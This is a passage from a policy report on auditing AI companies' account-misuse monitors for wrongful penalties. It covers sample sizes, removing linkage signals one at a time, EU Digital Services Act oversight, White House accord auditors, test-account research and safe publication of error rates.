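With that many accounts, the company should expect about 23 wrong flags in the first group and 47 in the second. The estimated gap would be 0.21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.35. That would be good evidence of a gap but only a rough estimate of its size. With 1,000 accounts per group, two wrong flags in the first group and four in the second would give an interval from about −0.28 to 0.68 points. A company with that result should not announce that it found no disparity, because it could easily have missed one.

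Reviewers mainly need to determine which flagged accounts are innocent, rather than read all 23,400 accounts. The company already knows roughly how many innocent accounts each group has, because nearly all users are innocent. If 0.1% of each group misuses the service and the monitor catches 90% of them, reviewers would have about 34 flagged accounts to check in the first group and 57 in the second. This makes the comparison practical for most languages with many users, though a language with few users may not have the 11,700 needed.

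A company that makes 20 such comparisons should expect about one to show a significant difference by chance, even if its monitor treats everyone alike. Using a stricter significance level of 0.25% for each comparison guards against this, but raises the number of innocent accounts needed to about 22,300 per group.

Similarity-based enforcement adds another complication. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but a rule about shared addresses can wrongly flag a whole office at once. If wrong flags always came in batches of ten, the company would need about ten times as many accounts, or 117,000 per group. With fewer accounts, mistakes at a few offices could falsely suggest a pattern of discrimination or hide a real one.

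Equal false positive rates are only one measure of fairness, so the company should also report precision and the share of misusers caught in each group. It should choose the groups and measures before it sees the results.

### Removing one signal at a time

Once the company finds a gap, it can rebuild the monitor without each linkage signal in turn and run every version on the same accounts. It has to restart the whole process each time because a signal can affect one account through another account's flag. If a shared address led the company to flag Ana, and her flag then raised Ben's score, deleting the address only from Ben's record would leave that effect in place.

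In this invented example, the service has 1,000 misusers, 100,000 innocent recent immigrants and 900,000 other innocent users.

| Signal removed | Misusers caught | Innocent immigrants flagged | Other innocent users flagged | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 0.70 points |
| Language | 898 | 700 | 2,700 | 0.40 points |
| Internet address | 885 | 400 | 1,800 | 0.20 points |
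| Payment card | 780 | 900 | 2,250 | 0.65 points |
| Device | 700 | 950 | 2,520 | 0.67 points |
| Language and internet address | 870 | 250 | 1,800 | 0.05 points |

The payment card and device signals are worth keeping unless the misuse is very minor. Without the card signal, the monitor would spare 550 innocent people but miss 120 misusers, or fewer than five people spared for each misuser missed. Removing language would spare 150 innocent people for each misuser missed, and removing the internet address would spare 100.

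The last row shows why the company also has to test combinations. The monitor misses two more misusers when language alone is removed and 15 more when the address alone is removed, but 30 more when both are removed, because each signal partly makes up for the absence of the other. Once the address is gone, also removing language spares only ten innocent people for each additional misuser missed.

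The best choice depends on how much harm the company prevents by stopping one misuser, compared with the harm of one wrongful flag:

| Harm prevented by stopping a misuser | Choice with the least total harm |
|---|---|
| Between 5 and 10 times the harm of a wrongful flag | Remove language and address |
| Between 10 and 92 times | Remove only the address |
| Between 92 and 150 times | Remove only language |
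| More than 150 times | Keep both |

These ranges don't account for who is wrongly flagged. If stopping a misuser prevents 100 times the harm of a wrongful flag, removing language leads to slightly less total harm, but removing the address leaves a gap of 0.2 points instead of 0.4. A company could reasonably accept a little more total harm to avoid concentrating it on immigrants. It could also drop the address from its spam monitor but keep it for detecting threats of violence, or let a shared address trigger a review but never a ban.

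Tests like this tend to exaggerate the value of existing signals. If the monitor found most known misusers through shared addresses, a version without addresses will miss many of them, and the records won't include misusers whom a different signal would have caught. The company should give extra weight to the misusers it found by random rechecking. It should also try the new monitor on a random portion of accounts before using it on all of them, since scammers may adapt to the change.

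### Regulators and researchers in Europe

A company that audits itself can choose convenient samples or a generous definition of misuse, so outsiders should be able to check its work. The EU's Digital Services Act offers the strongest powers for this, and its strictest tier has included ChatGPT since August 31, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet duties such as assessing risks to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination.

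The designation also brings yearly independent audits and access for outside researchers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and judge what OpenAI has done about them. Other researchers are entitled only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which would help little here because account penalties are private.

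It is unclear how far these powers reach, because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. A researcher could make a similar argument about the misuse monitor, since a banned user loses search along with the rest of the account. OpenAI could object that sharing the data would expose weaknesses in its security. The DSA allows that objection, but a company that raises it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, such as totals for each language.

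The public will be able to read some audit results. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a searchable library of the risk assessments and audit reports that the largest services must publish. They find these documents long, legalistic and often hard to understand.

The DSA's standard transparency reports must include some of the figures needed for a fairness audit. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026) lists appeals, reversals, the share of automated decisions and indicators of their accuracy, with breakdowns by EU country and month. The law also requires the largest online platforms to report accuracy for each official EU language, but this requirement does not cover search engines, or languages such as Arabic and Turkish that are not official in the EU.

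The template also fits AI services poorly. Anthropic filled it in for the parts of Claude.ai that the DSA covers, but noted that the format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The European Commission could add error rates for account penalties to the template. It discussed the reports with large services and national regulators on December 2, 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

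### The auditors in the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the auditors are to assess whether the companies' controls on their models work, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.

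The accord's audits do not appear to cover harm to wrongly penalized users. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) mentions neither account bans nor discrimination in its description of the text. It does report that auditors will check whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An ambitious auditor might argue that a monitor that bans innocent people is not operating as intended, but nothing in the accord obliges a company to agree. An auditor who looked only at missed threats might even push a company toward lower thresholds and more wrongful bans.

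The companies also have a lot of freedom to choose their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells this kind of audit and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is sound. A firm that helped design a monitor should not judge whether it is fair.

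The AI companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could add a review of wrongful penalties to its auditor's contract now at little extra cost, because the auditor will already be examining its detection systems.

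### Researchers with test accounts

Researchers without access to a company's data could open pairs of accounts that differ only in language, time zone or type of network, send the same harmless prompts from both, and count how many accounts in each group the company penalizes.

This works for large gaps. By the same formula, distinguishing a 2% penalty rate from a 20% rate takes about 45 accounts per group, or 90 in total. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.4% would take more than 23,000 in total, almost as many as the Chinese laboratories allegedly used to copy Claude.

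Test accounts can also be flagged because of how the test is run. Dozens of new accounts that send identical prompts on a schedule are a coordinated network, and the monitor may treat them as one. If they share a payment card or an address, a flag on one account may spread to the rest, and the researchers won't learn how the monitor treats ordinary users. They could instead recruit real users who agree to report any penalties, or study lighter penalties such as refusals, which they can test thousands of times from a single account.

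Researchers may lose their own accounts too, along with the tools they need for other work. Under a safe harbor, the company would promise not to suspend or sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow published rules. AI researchers asked companies for this kind of protection in an open letter in 2024.

For an audit of misuse monitors, the promise would need to cover accounts that the company can't identify until the test is over, because it might treat them more leniently if it knew they belonged to researchers. The researchers could register their accounts with a university or regulator and reveal the list after the test. The company would then restore any of those accounts it had penalized and clear anyone it had linked to them. To stop a distillation network from claiming to be a research project, the rules could admit only verified researchers, limit the number of accounts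 and forbid prompts that seek dangerous information.

### Would publication help people evade the monitor?

The risk that scammers will read an audit is a good reason to keep detection rules secret, but a much weaker reason to hide error rates. If a company reports that it flags 0.4% of innocent Vietnamese speakers, a scammer does not learn whether cards, devices or timing got his accounts flagged. A reseller with 20,000 accounts already knows how often it loses them, but an innocent person with one account has no comparable information.

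Publishing some audit figures would help evaders. If a company announced that it caught 90% of scams in English but only half in Hausa, scammers would have a reason to switch to Hausa. They could also use the results of removing each signal to learn which signals they most need to avoid. An outside auditor should see both sets of figures, but the company can leave them out of its public report.

Publishing false positive rates could also expose weaknesses in the monitor, because a very low rate in one language may mean that the monitor hardly works in that language. Delaying publication by six months or grouping small languages together would reduce this risk.

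Every six months, a company could safely publish:

- The number of active accounts, and the number that received each type of penalty, including extra checks and identity checks.
- The share of penalties that relied partly or entirely on links to other accounts.
- The share of penalties that blind reviewers found to be wrong in a random sample, with a separate figure for penalties based on links.
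- The false positive rate by language, region and type of network, with confidence intervals and the number of innocent accounts behind each rate.
- Appeals, reversals and the median time to a decision for the same groups.
- The number of accounts it restored without an appeal, including those it had penalized because of a link to someone it later cleared.
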